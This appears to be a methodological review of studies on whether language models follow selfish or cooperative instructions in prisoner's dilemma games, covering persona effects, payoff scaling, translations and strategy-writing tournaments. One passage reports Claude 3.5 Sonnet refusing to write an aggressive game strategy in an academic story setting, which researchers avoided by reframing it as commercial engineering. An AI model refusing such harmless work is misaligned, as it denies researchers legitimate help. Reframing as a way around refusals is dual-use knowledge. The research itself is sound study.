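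Both players split in about 74% of rounds. The five characters the researchers classed as self-interested stole more than the prosocial ones, but mutual splitting was still their most common outcome. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most sessions, so the characters could make little difference.

The result shows that a selfish backstory doesn't reliably produce selfish play in small models, but it is weaker evidence that the models disobeyed. The partner had no fixed strategy and mostly cooperated, so splitting may have been a profitable way to keep it cooperating. The conversations may also have encouraged friendliness. The grouping of characters also complicates the result. The researchers had Claude classify the characters by personality traits, and it put the character who trains to win and always wants to be ahead in the "Principled" group, one of the two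 most cooperative. The study ran only one session per character, model and temperature, which is too few to compare individual characters with confidence.

### Stated goals and the format of the prompt

A stated goal, such as the one-sentence instructions Pal and colleagues used, is easier to compare with a best reply. Phelps and Russell describe an earlier experiment by Horton, who told versions of GPT-3 "You only care about your own payoff". The newer versions tended to choose the more selfish division of money, while the wording did not affect the older ones.

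A model can still be sensitive to how an instruction is presented, even when the instruction states the goal. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tested four models from 2025 with one persona, a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns and stays competitive. The persona was written as ordinary prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table, with nearly the same content each time.

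When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for ten rounds, they cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose persona and in 23.0% with the bulleted one. Switching from prose to bullets also lowered cooperation by 77.7 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.7 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.3 in DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only one format would have found GPT-5.2 either cooperative despite the instruction or fairly selfish, depending on the format.

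It is unclear why GPT-5.2 cooperated less with the bulleted list. The list may have emphasized the competitive part of the persona by putting it on its own line, but the table did this too, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose.

Neither format produced ideal selfish play. Two players who cooperated until the known last round and then defected would have had a cooperation rate of 90%. The 98.2% rate with the prose means that the players cooperated in at least 82% of their last-round moves. With the bulleted persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated far less and earned 1.48 points per round less than with the prose, so it did worse at the goal in the prompt.

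The choice of partner can also hide an effect of format. When copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the prose and table versions differed by 1.2 points. Against the four scripted partners in the same study, the average absolute difference was 59 points. A check for sensitivity to wording therefore needs to use the same partners as the main experiment.

### Names for the moves

Instructions about the game can convey their own moral message. Another part of *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* kept the prose persona and the payoffs but changed the description of the moves. The new version described "cooperate" as cooperating fairly with the other person and "defect" as exploiting them for personal gain. It also left out the name "prisoner's dilemma".

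Moral names raised cooperation substantially in only one of the four models, GPT-5.2, where cooperation between copies rose by 19.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's rate rose by 2.2 points. The changes for Claude (up 0.8) and Gemini (down 9.0) were not statistically significant.

The GPT-5.2 result needs some caution. A rise of 19.3 points is possible only if the model's rate under the standard description was at most 80.7%, but the prose persona produced 98.2% in the comparison of formats. Either some other setting differed between the two sets of games, or the rate varies a lot between runs of the same design.

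Moral names for moves could influence a model in either direction. A word like "exploit" may discourage a model from making the move, but it also tells a model with a selfish role which move fits that role. Experimenters who want to know whether a model can work out selfish play from the payoffs should avoid such hints. The labels in Phelps and Russell's games, such as Project Green and Project Blue, are better for this purpose, but the wording of the background story still had modest effects when they replaced the word "investment" with "donation" or removed it.

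The relationship between the players can matter much more. Phelps and Russell cite an experiment in which Lorè and Heydari presented the same games as a meeting between company heads, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between rival employees or a chat between friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated at the maximum rate in the version with friends and at the minimum rate in the other three. A selfish instruction thus has more cooperation to overcome in a story about friends than in one about business.

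### Advice on wording

The safest instruction states one goal in terms of the payoffs and specifies how the other player's payoff counts. A selfish player could be told, "Your only goal is to finish the whole game with as many points as possible. The other player's points do not matter to you." A competitive player could be told, "Your only goal is to finish the game with more points than the other player." The rules should then leave out what the players want. Researchers interested in roles can add one as a separate condition.

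The default condition should omit the goal. A cooperative instruction should have the same length, format and position in the prompt as the selfish one, for example: "Your only goal is for both players together to finish with as many points as possible." Otherwise, a difference in how well models follow the two instructions could come from how the instructions are presented rather than from their goals.

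A thousand games with one phrasing of an instruction give a precise estimate of that phrasing's effect, but the estimate may not hold for a close paraphrase, as the experience with bullets and prose shows. It is better to write at least five or six versions of each instruction, play fewer games with each, and report the range of cooperation rates as well as the average. Each version should appear with both orders of the moves and with the labels swapped.

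It would also help to vary the strength of the instruction, from caring somewhat more about one's own points to caring about nothing else. Unconditional partners are best for this test because cooperating with them never earns the model more points. If cooperation falls steadily as the wording gets stronger, the model is probably weighing the instruction against some other tendency. If cooperation stays the same, confusion about the game becomes more likely.

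Finally, the researcher should decide how to treat refusals and unreadable answers before seeing the results. A sensible rule is to repeat the request once after an unreadable answer, record every refusal as its own outcome, and report the cooperation rate twice, counting missing moves first as defection and then as cooperation. If the two rates lead to different conclusions, the experiment needs a better answer format or more games.

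## Checking that the model reads the instruction as intended

A model can understand the word "selfish" and still choose the wrong move because it has misread the payoffs or the story around them. An experimenter who only counts moves would then record the mistake as cooperation despite the instruction. The persona effect, which is the cooperation rate under a cooperative instruction minus the rate under a selfish one, helps to catch such mistakes. It is negative when a model cooperates more under the selfish instruction. In a large experiment that tested five recent models under ten versions of the payoffs each, it was negative in 29 of the 50 combinations.

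### Two traits in five languages

That experiment grew out of an earlier one in which the instructions mostly worked. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) introduced a program that builds prompts from a description of a game, has language models play each other and records their moves. Each agent received either a cooperative or a selfish trait. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large played ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Agents did not know their partner's trait, and they knew the number of rounds in only half of the games. The experiment produced 72,000 decisions.

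In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were penalties, which the agents were supposed to keep as low as possible. The standard version used these numbers (the first figure in each cell is the row player's):

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Option B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Option A is defection and option B is cooperation. A player who chooses A loses 6 instead of 10 if the other player chooses A, and 0 instead of 2 if the other player chooses B.

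Pairs of selfish agents mostly defected, and their penalties were high and varied little. In mixed pairs, the selfish agent exploited the cooperative one. Buscemi and colleagues report that knowing the number of rounds made no difference to selfish pairs, but in the same passage they report that penalties were higher in all settings when the number was unknown.

Each player loses 60 over ten rounds of mutual defection and 20 over ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Two selfish agents that didn't know when the game would end therefore had a good reason to try cooperating, but it seems they seldom did. The models may have taken "selfish" as an order to defect and given less weight to their own totals.

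The paper reports penalties instead of cooperation rates, so it can't show exactly how much cooperation remained. For example, if a pair's penalties add up to 10 per round on average, the players might have taken turns exploiting each other, which gives a cooperation rate of 50%. Or they might have both defected in three quarters of the rounds and both cooperated in the rest, which gives 25%.

### The same game in different units

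*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalties, languages and two traits, but with newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompt told each agent either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish", and every pairing of traits occurred equally often. The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1000. When both players cooperate, each receives a penalty of 0.02 per round at the smallest factor and 2,000 at the largest. The five models made 200,000 decisions in total.

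Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number should not change how anyone plays. If one plan would give a player a total penalty of 40 points and another 55, a factor of 10 raises these to 400 and 550, and the first is still lower. The same is true of expected penalties when the player is unsure what the partner will do. It is also true for a cooperative player, because the combined penalty of both players grows by the same factor. The factor also cancels out of the threshold for cooperating in a game with an uncertain end, (T − R)/(T − P), which is one third here at every scale.

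This argument assumes that a penalty of 20 is exactly ten times as bad as a penalty of 2. A person facing real years in prison might not weigh them that way, and could become more cautious as the numbers grew. But Option A would still carry a smaller penalty than Option B in any single round.

All five models nevertheless changed their behaviour by more than chance would explain. Grok changed the most, cooperating in 27% of moves at a factor of 0.01 and 91% at a factor of 2. The gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates was 24 percentage points for GPT, 19 for Gemini, about 10 for Qwen and 8 for Claude. The models did not all change in the same direction, so an average over all five hides much of the change. Huynh and colleagues note that even large changes in real stakes usually affect people only modestly, and that much of the change in the models happened at factors of 1 or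 less, where no human player would notice a meaningful difference.

The language of the prompt also affected cooperation, again in different ways for different models. At a factor of 1, Claude cooperated in 26% of moves in Vietnamese and 69% in Chinese, while GPT cooperated in 47% in Arabic and 86% in English. Language had little consistent effect across models, accounting for only 1.5% of the variation in cooperation between conditions, but the combination of model and language accounted for another 17%.

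### Instructions that worked backwards

These rates combine cooperative and selfish agents. The persona effect separates them and shows a much bigger problem than sensitivity to units. The first two columns of figures below are the published effects, averaged over the factors named. The last two are cooperation rates at a factor of 1, calculated from the published averages and effects, given that half of the agents had each trait.

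| Model | Persona effect, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, factors 0.25 to 1000 | Cooperative agents' rate, factor 1 | Selfish agents' rate, factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.46 | +0.22 | 89% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.22 | +0.21 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.14 | +0.02 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.44 | −0.30 | 65% | 97% |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.91 | −0.68 | 7% | 77% |

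At factors of 0.25 and above, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when the prompt called them selfish, as intended. The traits made almost no difference to GPT, and Grok and Qwen cooperated more when called selfish. At the two smallest factors, all five models cooperated more when called selfish.

A negative persona effect in the last column means that the selfish instruction produced more cooperation than the cooperative one, so the model must be responding to the words in a way the experimenter did not intend. Default kindness cannot explain this result. A model that was kind by default and ignored the instruction completely would cooperate equally often with either trait, so its persona effect would be zero. If it obeyed in part, the effect would be positive but small. The column therefore does not measure how kind these models remained under a selfish instruction.

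Qwen is the clearest case. Over all ten factors, it cooperated in 7.2% of moves when told to be cooperative and 79.8% when told to be selfish. The difference is too large for the instruction to have had no effect.

The strategic reasons a selfish player can have to cooperate in a repeated game don't explain Qwen's behaviour. They don't account for its cooperative agents defecting in 93% of their moves, and selfish and cooperative agents met the same mix of partners. Qwen also barely reciprocated. Huynh and colleagues estimate that its cooperation rate was about 75 percentage points higher after it had cooperated in the previous round than after it had defected, but about 10 points lower after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. An agent cooperating to keep a useful partner would have cooperated more after its partner cooperated.

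GPT's near-zero effect is harder to interpret. The traits may have had little influence on its choices, or it may have followed them in some languages and games and acted against them in others.

Unreadable answers can't account for the reversals, because they determined at most 2% of the decisions in any run. When three attempts in a row produced no clear choice, the program recorded a defection, which could make cooperative agents look less cooperative if they gave more unclear answers.

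Some models can follow the prompt. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a positive persona effect at every factor, averaging +0.58 at the two smallest and +0.68 at the rest. At a factor of 1, it cooperated in about 98% of moves as a cooperative agent and 29% as a selfish one. Huynh and colleagues reported it separately only because its provider had labelled it a preview, so others might not be able to repeat the test. The same project also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large at factors of 0.1, 1 and 10. In those models, pairs of cooperative agents consistently received lower penalties than pairs of selfish ones.

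Neither this experiment nor the one by Buscemi and colleagues reports a condition with no trait, which makes the reversals much harder to explain. If Qwen cooperates in 80% of moves by default, the selfish instruction had no effect and the cooperative one caused nearly all of the defection. If it cooperates in 7% of moves by default, the cooperative instruction had no effect and the selfish one caused nearly all of the cooperation. If its default rate is 40%, both instructions backfired.

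### Penalties that look like rewards

One possible cause is the use of penalties. Suppose a model reads the numbers in the table above as points to collect. Choosing B then earns 10 points instead of 6 if the other player chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player chooses B, so a selfish player should choose B. The players' combined total is highest, at 12, if both choose A. The misread game is another prisoner's dilemma, with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, but A is now cooperation and B is defection, the reverse of the intended game.

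This is true of any prisoner's dilemma written in penalties. A model that reads the penalties as rewards will still see an ordinary dilemma, so nothing in the table will reveal the mistake. If it then follows its assigned trait, the experimenter will record selfish agents as cooperators and cooperative agents as defectors. The misreading would explain both halves of Qwen's reversal.

There is some evidence that models make this mistake. In an earlier study with the same design, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to be maximising its penalties when it played in Vietnamese at a factor of 0.1. The mistake is easy to make. The same paper describes Option A as defection but lists the payoffs as T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, which is correct only if the numbers are rewards and Option A is cooperation.

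In the 2026 experiment, however, the researchers did not test whether the models understood the penalties. They checked that the recorded penalties matched the recorded moves, but they state that this was not a test of comprehension. They also told the models explicitly in the prompts that lower penalties were better. If misreading the penalties caused the reversals, it is unclear why Claude and Gemini 3.5 read them correctly at a factor of 0.25 but incorrectly at 0.1. Misreading is a plausible but so far untested cause of the reversals, particularly Qwen's.

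### Cooperating with the police

Huynh and colleagues think Qwen and Grok most likely misunderstood whom to cooperate with. Their prompt used the traditional story about two suspects under interrogation, in which confessing counts as defection. But in everyday language, a suspect who confesses is cooperating with the police. A model told to be cooperative might therefore confess, which the experimenter would record as a defection.

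This is a conjecture that the researchers did not test, and they make no claim about what caused the reversal. It better explains why cooperative agents defected than why selfish agents cooperated. A selfish suspect still wants a short sentence, and confessing shortens it whatever the other prisoner does. The conjecture explains the whole reversal only if the model also treated "selfish" as the opposite of helping the police and ignored its own penalties. The neutral names of the moves also count against this explanation, because a model had to infer that Option A meant confessing.

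The story also stayed the same at every factor, so it can't fully explain why Claude and Gemini 3.5 followed their traits at some factors and reversed them at others.

Changing the story would be an easy way to test the idea. For another purpose, Buscemi and colleagues replaced the interrogation with a plane crash whose survivors decide whether to hunt together, and described the consequences in words instead of numbers. Cooperation stayed high, and when asked, the models recognised the disguised game as a prisoner's dilemma. But this result is little evidence about the reversals, because the traits had worked normally on those models before the story was changed.

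### Contradictory translations

The Arabic and Chinese prompts contained contradictory sentences about the player's goal. Averages over all five languages may therefore include many games in which the model had no clear goal to follow.

The published rates show how much of the reversal this could explain, because the overall cooperation rate in a language limits how far the two traits can differ there. At a factor of 10, Grok cooperated in 100% of moves in English, French and Vietnamese, so both its cooperative and its selfish agents must have cooperated all the time. In Arabic and Chinese, it cooperated in only about 70% of moves. Practically all of Grok's persona effect at that factor, which averaged −0.21 over the five languages, therefore came from Arabic and Chinese, where it must have averaged about −0.5. Nearly all of Grok's reversal at a factor of 1000 also came from those two languages.

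An experimenter who ran Grok only in English at a factor of 10 would have found no reversal and no response to the traits.

The contradictory sentences explain much less of what the other models did. At a factor of 1, Qwen's persona effect was −0.70. Even if its effects in Arabic and Chinese were as negative as the cooperation rates there allow, its effect in the other three languages must average about −0.6 or lower. The same calculation for Gemini 3.5 at a factor of 0.1 gives about −0.66 or lower. Grok also reversed its traits in the other three languages at the smallest factor, with an average effect of −0.4 or lower.

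The translations also weaken the evidence on language effects. For instance, Claude's high cooperation rate in Chinese could come from the language or from the faulty goal sentence. The comparison between English, French and Vietnamese is more reliable. At a factor of 1, Claude's cooperation rates in those languages were 44%, 37% and 26%, respectively.

### Numbers below one

At a factor of 0.1, the four penalties become 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Something about these small numbers seems to have caused Claude and Gemini 3.5 to reverse their traits. Decimals alone don't explain the reversal, because both models followed their traits at a factor of 0.25, which also produces decimals (0.5, 1.5 and 2.5). The two smallest factors are the only ones at which no penalty is greater than 1.

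Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may represent numbers below one differently. These numbers are rare in descriptions of rewards, and models split them into different tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) from whole numbers. The researchers also suggest that when the penalties are tiny, the fixed parts of the prompt (the story, the trait and the goal) may influence the model more than the penalties do. They propose to test this by removing the story or the trait while keeping the table of penalties.

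In one small test with Gemini 3.5, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed the overall cooperation rate by only about one percentage point, whereas raising the factor from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten. So an extra zero at the end of a number is unlikely to explain why cooperation depends on the factor.

But the overall cooperation rate doesn't reliably show whether a model understood its trait. Between factors of 0.1 and 1, Gemini's overall rate rose from 69% to 77%, while its persona effect went from −0.58 to +0.24. Selfish agents' cooperation rate fell from about 98% to 65% and cooperative agents' rose from about 41% to 89%, so the two changes largely cancelled out. A change of format could in principle also reverse the effect of the traits without changing the average, so researchers should report the persona effect for every such test.

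These causes can also combine. A model might understand penalties of 2 and 6 correctly but treat 0.2 and 0.6 as scores to maximise, which would fit the results for Gemini 3.5 and Claude. Differences in post-training may explain why Gemini 3.1 did not have this problem. Researchers should not treat Qwen's 77% as a sign that the model is especially generous.

### Checks to run first

A short pilot could have caught most of these problems. Such a pilot should use the same prompt, language and payoffs as the main experiment, because a model can pass the check in English with whole-number payoffs and fail it in another condition.

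The first thing to find out is whether the model understands the payoffs. The experimenter can give separate copies of the model the full prompt, including the trait, and ask:

- What penalty do you receive if you choose Option A and the other player chooses Option B?
- Is a total penalty of 20 better or worse for you than a total of 60?
- Which pair of moves gives the two players the lowest combined penalty?

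Using separate copies of the model for the questions and the game is better, because answering the questions could change how a model plays. The experimenter should also look at each answer instead of an average score. A model could read every number in the table correctly, wrongly believe that higher numbers are better, and still answer nine of ten questions correctly. General questions about game theory can't replace questions about the prompt. The models that Buscemi and colleagues tested knew the prisoner's dilemma and its standard strategies well, but a model can know these and still not know which option is defection in a particular prompt.

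Subtracting each penalty in the standard table from 10 turns it into a gain. Each player then gets 4 points if both choose A and 8 if both choose B. If they choose differently, one gets 10 and the other gets 0. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, this adds the same amount to every possible total, so the best moves stay the same. If the persona effect turns positive with gains, the model was probably misreading the penalties.

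Running both versions with and without the interrogation story would show whether the story also matters. If the effect becomes positive when the story is removed but the penalties remain, the idea that the model reads "cooperate" as cooperating with the police becomes much more convincing. Stating the goal in terms of the payoffs would also help, because an instruction to minimise both players' combined penalty leaves no doubt about whom to cooperate with.

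In the experiments above, Option A was always defection, so a model that prefers the first option, or the letter A, would appear less cooperative. If this preference were equally strong for both traits, it would cancel out of the persona effect, but it would still distort the selfish agents' cooperation rate. Swapping the labels in half of the games, and separately swapping the order of the options, shows how large the distortion is. An agent that keeps choosing Option A after the labels are swapped is responding to the label.

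An experimenter can create a neutral condition just by removing the trait line. The program that Buscemi and colleagues released already allows this, since an agent's personality can be set to "None".

Finally, the first move of each game is worth checking separately. The model has seen only the prompt at that point, so a difference between traits can't be a reaction to the partner. A cooperative agent that opens with defection has probably misread the prompt, since it has nothing to retaliate against. A selfish agent that opens with cooperation may be trying to win over its partner, so its move in a known last round is a better test of whether it understood.

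Huynh and colleagues found that first-round cooperation rates already varied with the factor, by 76 percentage points for Grok and 37 for Gemini 3.5. The models' response to the size of the numbers must therefore begin with how they read the prompt. These figures combine the two traits, so they don't show whether the reversal also begins with how the models read the prompt.

Collecting a first move takes only one request. With 100 independent first moves per trait, the standard error of the persona effect is at most about 0.07, small enough to distinguish an effect of +0.2 or −0.2 from zero. If the effect is clearly negative, the experimenter should fix the prompt and rerun the pilot before counting any selfish agent's cooperative moves as residual cooperation.

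## Asking for a whole strategy instead of single moves

A model that chooses one move at a time has to read the history correctly and follow its goal in every round. An experimenter can remove both requirements by asking the model for a complete strategy before the game and having a program carry it out. If the model is told to be aggressive and still cooperates, the cooperation then comes from a written plan that the experimenter can read and test.

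### From a written plan to a tournament

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has four steps:

1. The model reads the rules of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and describes in plain language how an aggressive, cooperative or neutral player should play. It writes 25 strategies for each of these three attitudes.
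2. A language model translates each description into a Python program that takes the history of play and returns the next move. ChatGPT-4o did this for both models.
3. The researchers check that the programs are safe and that they run. They fix a bug by hand if the intention is clear, and otherwise ask for a new strategy.
4. All 75 programs play one another in matches of 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

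Earlier research found that models choosing single moves sometimes failed to notice that an opponent was copying them. A program doesn't misread the history like this, and it doesn't drift from its plan after hundreds of rounds. The method also needs only a few requests per strategy, whereas a 1,000-round match played move by move would need 1,000 requests per player.

A drawback of this method is that the described strategy must be translated into a program, which may not do what the description says. The program also stays fixed for the whole match. If an opening defection leads two programs to take turns defecting, they will continue until the match ends, while a model choosing move by move might break the pattern. The word "aggressive" is also ambiguous, since it could mean earning the most or finishing ahead of the opponent.

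*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses a related design in which models also submit Python programs, but each program can read the other's code. This changes what a selfish player should do, because its program can check in advance whether its partner will reciprocate.

### Results for two older models

ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% of moves against its cooperative strategies and in 30% against one another. The rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 15% and 21%. Some of this cooperation was clearly planned. For example, some strategies tried cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection in a row.

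For both models, aggressive strategies scored lower than cooperative ones. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, and Claude's earned 1.42, while each model's cooperative strategies earned about 3 when they played each other. The aggressive strategies also did poorly against eleven standard strategies written by people, so their low scores weren't only due to playing against strategies from the same model.

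ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies at least beat their cooperative partners, by about 540 points over 1,000 rounds. Those partners earned only 1.55 points a round. Claude's aggressive strategies finished roughly level with their partners, even though they often compared the two players' running totals.

The experiment may understate how much Claude resisted the instruction. One version of the prompt replaced the language of game theory with a story. In one of the original stories, academic researchers could share their findings or hide them, and Claude frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. Willis and colleagues solved this by changing the setting to commercial engineering, so the results don't include those refusals.

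### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The number of strategies, match length and payoffs stayed the same, but each model now translated its own strategies into code. The table shows the results for the direct prompt, which describes the game in game-theory terms.

| Model | Aggressive strategies' cooperation with cooperative ones | Aggressive strategies' cooperation with each other | Aggressive strategies' points per round against cooperative ones | Cooperative strategies' points per round among themselves |
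|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 0% | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 8% | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3% | 1% | 1.08 | 3.00 |

The instruction had a large effect on all four models. Their neutral strategies cooperated with one another in 88% to 100% of moves, so a cooperative instruction could raise the rate by at most 12 percentage points, while an aggressive one could lower it much more.

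Against a cooperative strategy, someone who asked for an aggressive strategy would have earned 0.6 to 1.9 points a round less than someone who asked for a cooperative one. The aggressive strategies finished only about 3 to 5 points ahead of their partners after 1,000 rounds, which is close to the largest possible lead over tit-for-tat, 5 points with these payoffs. A player can get that 5-point lead by always defecting, which earns 1,004 points over 1,000 rounds, or by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which earns 3,002.

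Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies cooperated somewhat more with each other than with cooperative strategies, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated only with partners that were not aggressive. These cooperation rates don't support Zúñiga Bolívar's description of the newer model as closely mirroring the older one.

### What the cooperative moves achieved

A cooperation rate doesn't show whether the partner cooperated in the same round. With these payoffs, two players together receive 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. If both cooperate in a share x of the rounds and exactly one cooperates in a share y, their combined payoff per round is 2 + 4x + 3y, and their cooperation rates add up to 2x + y. The published payoffs and cooperation rates are therefore enough to work out x and y. The results for aggressive strategies playing cooperative ones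 are:

| Model | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 59% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 13% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated in 30% of their moves, but almost always in rounds when the partner defected. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting, would produce this pattern against ordinary tit-for-tat. Each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other and each average 2.5 points a round.

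If about 15 of Claude's 25 aggressive strategies played suspicious tit-for-tat and the other ten always defected, they would cooperate in 30% of moves against tit-for-tat, earn 1.9 points a round against it, and never cooperate with one another. All three figures match the published results. Other mixtures of strategies could also fit, but this one would mean that Claude's remaining cooperation came from copying the opponent's last move and had little to do with generosity.

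The 30% rate is also imprecise. If Claude had written three more or three fewer strategies of this kind, the rate would have been 36% or 24%. Replaying the same 25 programs many times, as both studies did, doesn't reduce this uncertainty, but collecting more strategies would.

### Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro disobeyed

Of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have followed the instruction to be aggressive least closely. Its aggressive strategies cooperated in 63% of moves against cooperative ones, which Zúñiga Bolívar says blurs the boundary between its aggressive and neutral strategies. If "aggressive" means defecting as often as possible, Gemini followed the instruction poorly.

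However, Gemini's cooperation was an effective way to earn points. Its aggressive strategies earned more against cooperative partners than the other three models' aggressive strategies did, and they earned 1.99 points a round against each other, compared with 1.00 to 1.23 for the others. They also finished about as far ahead of their cooperative partners as the others did. A fully selfish player would cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner in 999 of 1,000 rounds, so by that standard Gemini cooperated too little.

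Gemini's strategies probably reflect partly skilful selfishness and partly a compromise between aggression and a habit of cooperating. A skilful selfish player would have earned close to 3 points a round, but Gemini's strategies earned 2.40. In 28% of rounds only one player cooperated, and each player was the one cooperating about equally often, which suggests that some of the strategies got stuck taking turns, as Claude's did.

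An experimenter can run each program against a partner that always cooperates and another that always defects. A selfish strategy might cooperate with them for a few rounds to learn how they respond, but cooperation that continues for hundreds of rounds is excess. The experimenter can then read the strategy's description to see whether the model planned the excess cooperation. The description may give a selfish reason, such as "restore cooperation after a successful exploitation, because mutual cooperation pays more", or an unselfish one, such as "avoid harming the other player unnecessarily".

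Results from move-by-move play are also inconclusive. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions. Zúñiga Bolívar's summary is that Gemini was aggressive and OpenAI's models were cooperative, which he sees as support for the 2026 findings. But when told to be aggressive, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the mildest strategies and GPT-5.4 Mini the harshest. A model's default aggressiveness may therefore be a poor guide to how it carries out an aggressive instruction.

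### Rewriting by self-criticism

Both studies also used a prompt style, based on Self-Refine, in which the model writes a strategy, lists the strategy's weaknesses and rewrites it to address them. With ChatGPT-4o, this raised the aggressive strategies' earnings against cooperative ones from 2.09 to 2.57 points a round. The cooperative strategies' earnings rose more, from 1.55 to 2.53. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, attribute the aggressive strategies' higher earnings to their cooperating more.

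That explanation fits only some of the newer models. The next table compares aggressive strategies before and after self-criticism, playing against cooperative strategies from the same model. The cooperation rates after rewriting are ranges because they come from the payoffs alone, which are consistent with more than one rate.

| Model | Points per round, before and after | Lead after 1,000 rounds, before and after | Cooperation rate, before and after |
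|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89, 2.82 | 3, 48 | 30%, 79–89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24, 2.29 | 5, 818 | 9%, 21–32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40, 2.41 | 3, 146 | 63%, 43–64% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.08, 1.43 | 5, 84 | 3%, 12–18% |

After self-criticism, Claude's strategies became mostly cooperative. They now earned almost as much as cooperative ones and had a slightly larger lead, but someone who judged obedience by counting defections would conclude that self-criticism had made Claude ignore the instruction to play selfishly.

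Gemini 2.5 Flash improved in a different way. Its rewritten strategies cooperated somewhat more, but they also became far better at exploiting their partners, and those partners earned only 1.47 points a round. The cooperative strategies had also gone through self-criticism, so part of the change may have occurred because the partners became easier to exploit.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rewriting barely changed what aggressive strategies earned against cooperative ones. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that the aggressive strategies' average payoff rose from 81% to 93% of the cooperative strategies' average. Most of this change came from the cooperative strategies, whose average payoff over all three attitudes fell by about 10%, while the aggressive strategies' average rose by only 3%.

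Hiding the game in a story could have a larger effect than self-criticism. With the story prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 2.40 points a round against cooperative ones, up from 1.08 with the direct prompt. To earn that much, the aggressive strategies must have cooperated in roughly 46% to 70% of moves, compared with 3% with the direct prompt.

### Checking the translation into code

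When each model turns its own strategies into code, a mild result can come from a mild plan or from faulty code. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini code the strategies of four Chinese models to make the models easier to compare.

| Model | Aggressive strategies' cooperation with cooperative ones | Aggressive strategies' cooperation with each other | Aggressive strategies' points per round against cooperative ones |
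|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 12% | 2.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29% | 3% | 1.88 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 28% | 1.84 |

Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies scored 1.004 points a round against cooperative ones, the same score that constant defection gets against tit-for-tat. But in the game with penalties, another Qwen model cooperated in about 80% of moves when the prompt called it selfish. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the Qwen3-Max result makes it less likely that Qwen models in general have a strong tendency to cooperate regardless of instructions.

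Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek cooperated with cooperative partners at nearly the same rate, but their strategies played differently. The payoffs show that Kimi's strategies took turns with their partners, as Claude's did, and finished with almost the same score as their partners, while DeepSeek's finished about 450 points ahead of theirs.

Using one translator keeps differences in the models' coding ability from affecting the results, but the translator could still misunderstand one model's writing more often than another's. Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 retranslate 8 of the 75 strategies in each set and then repeated a simulation of which attitude spreads through a population. The share of simulations that aggressive players won changed by at most four percentage points. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that this result doesn't depend on the translator, but the test was weak because almost nine tenths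 of the code stayed the same.

It would be better to have two models translate every strategy and compare the programs move by move. In a two-player game of ten rounds, the partner's earlier moves can form only 1,023 histories, so a computer can test them all. If two programs made from the same description choose different moves, either one translation is wrong or the description is ambiguous. Programs that use random numbers need several runs on each history.

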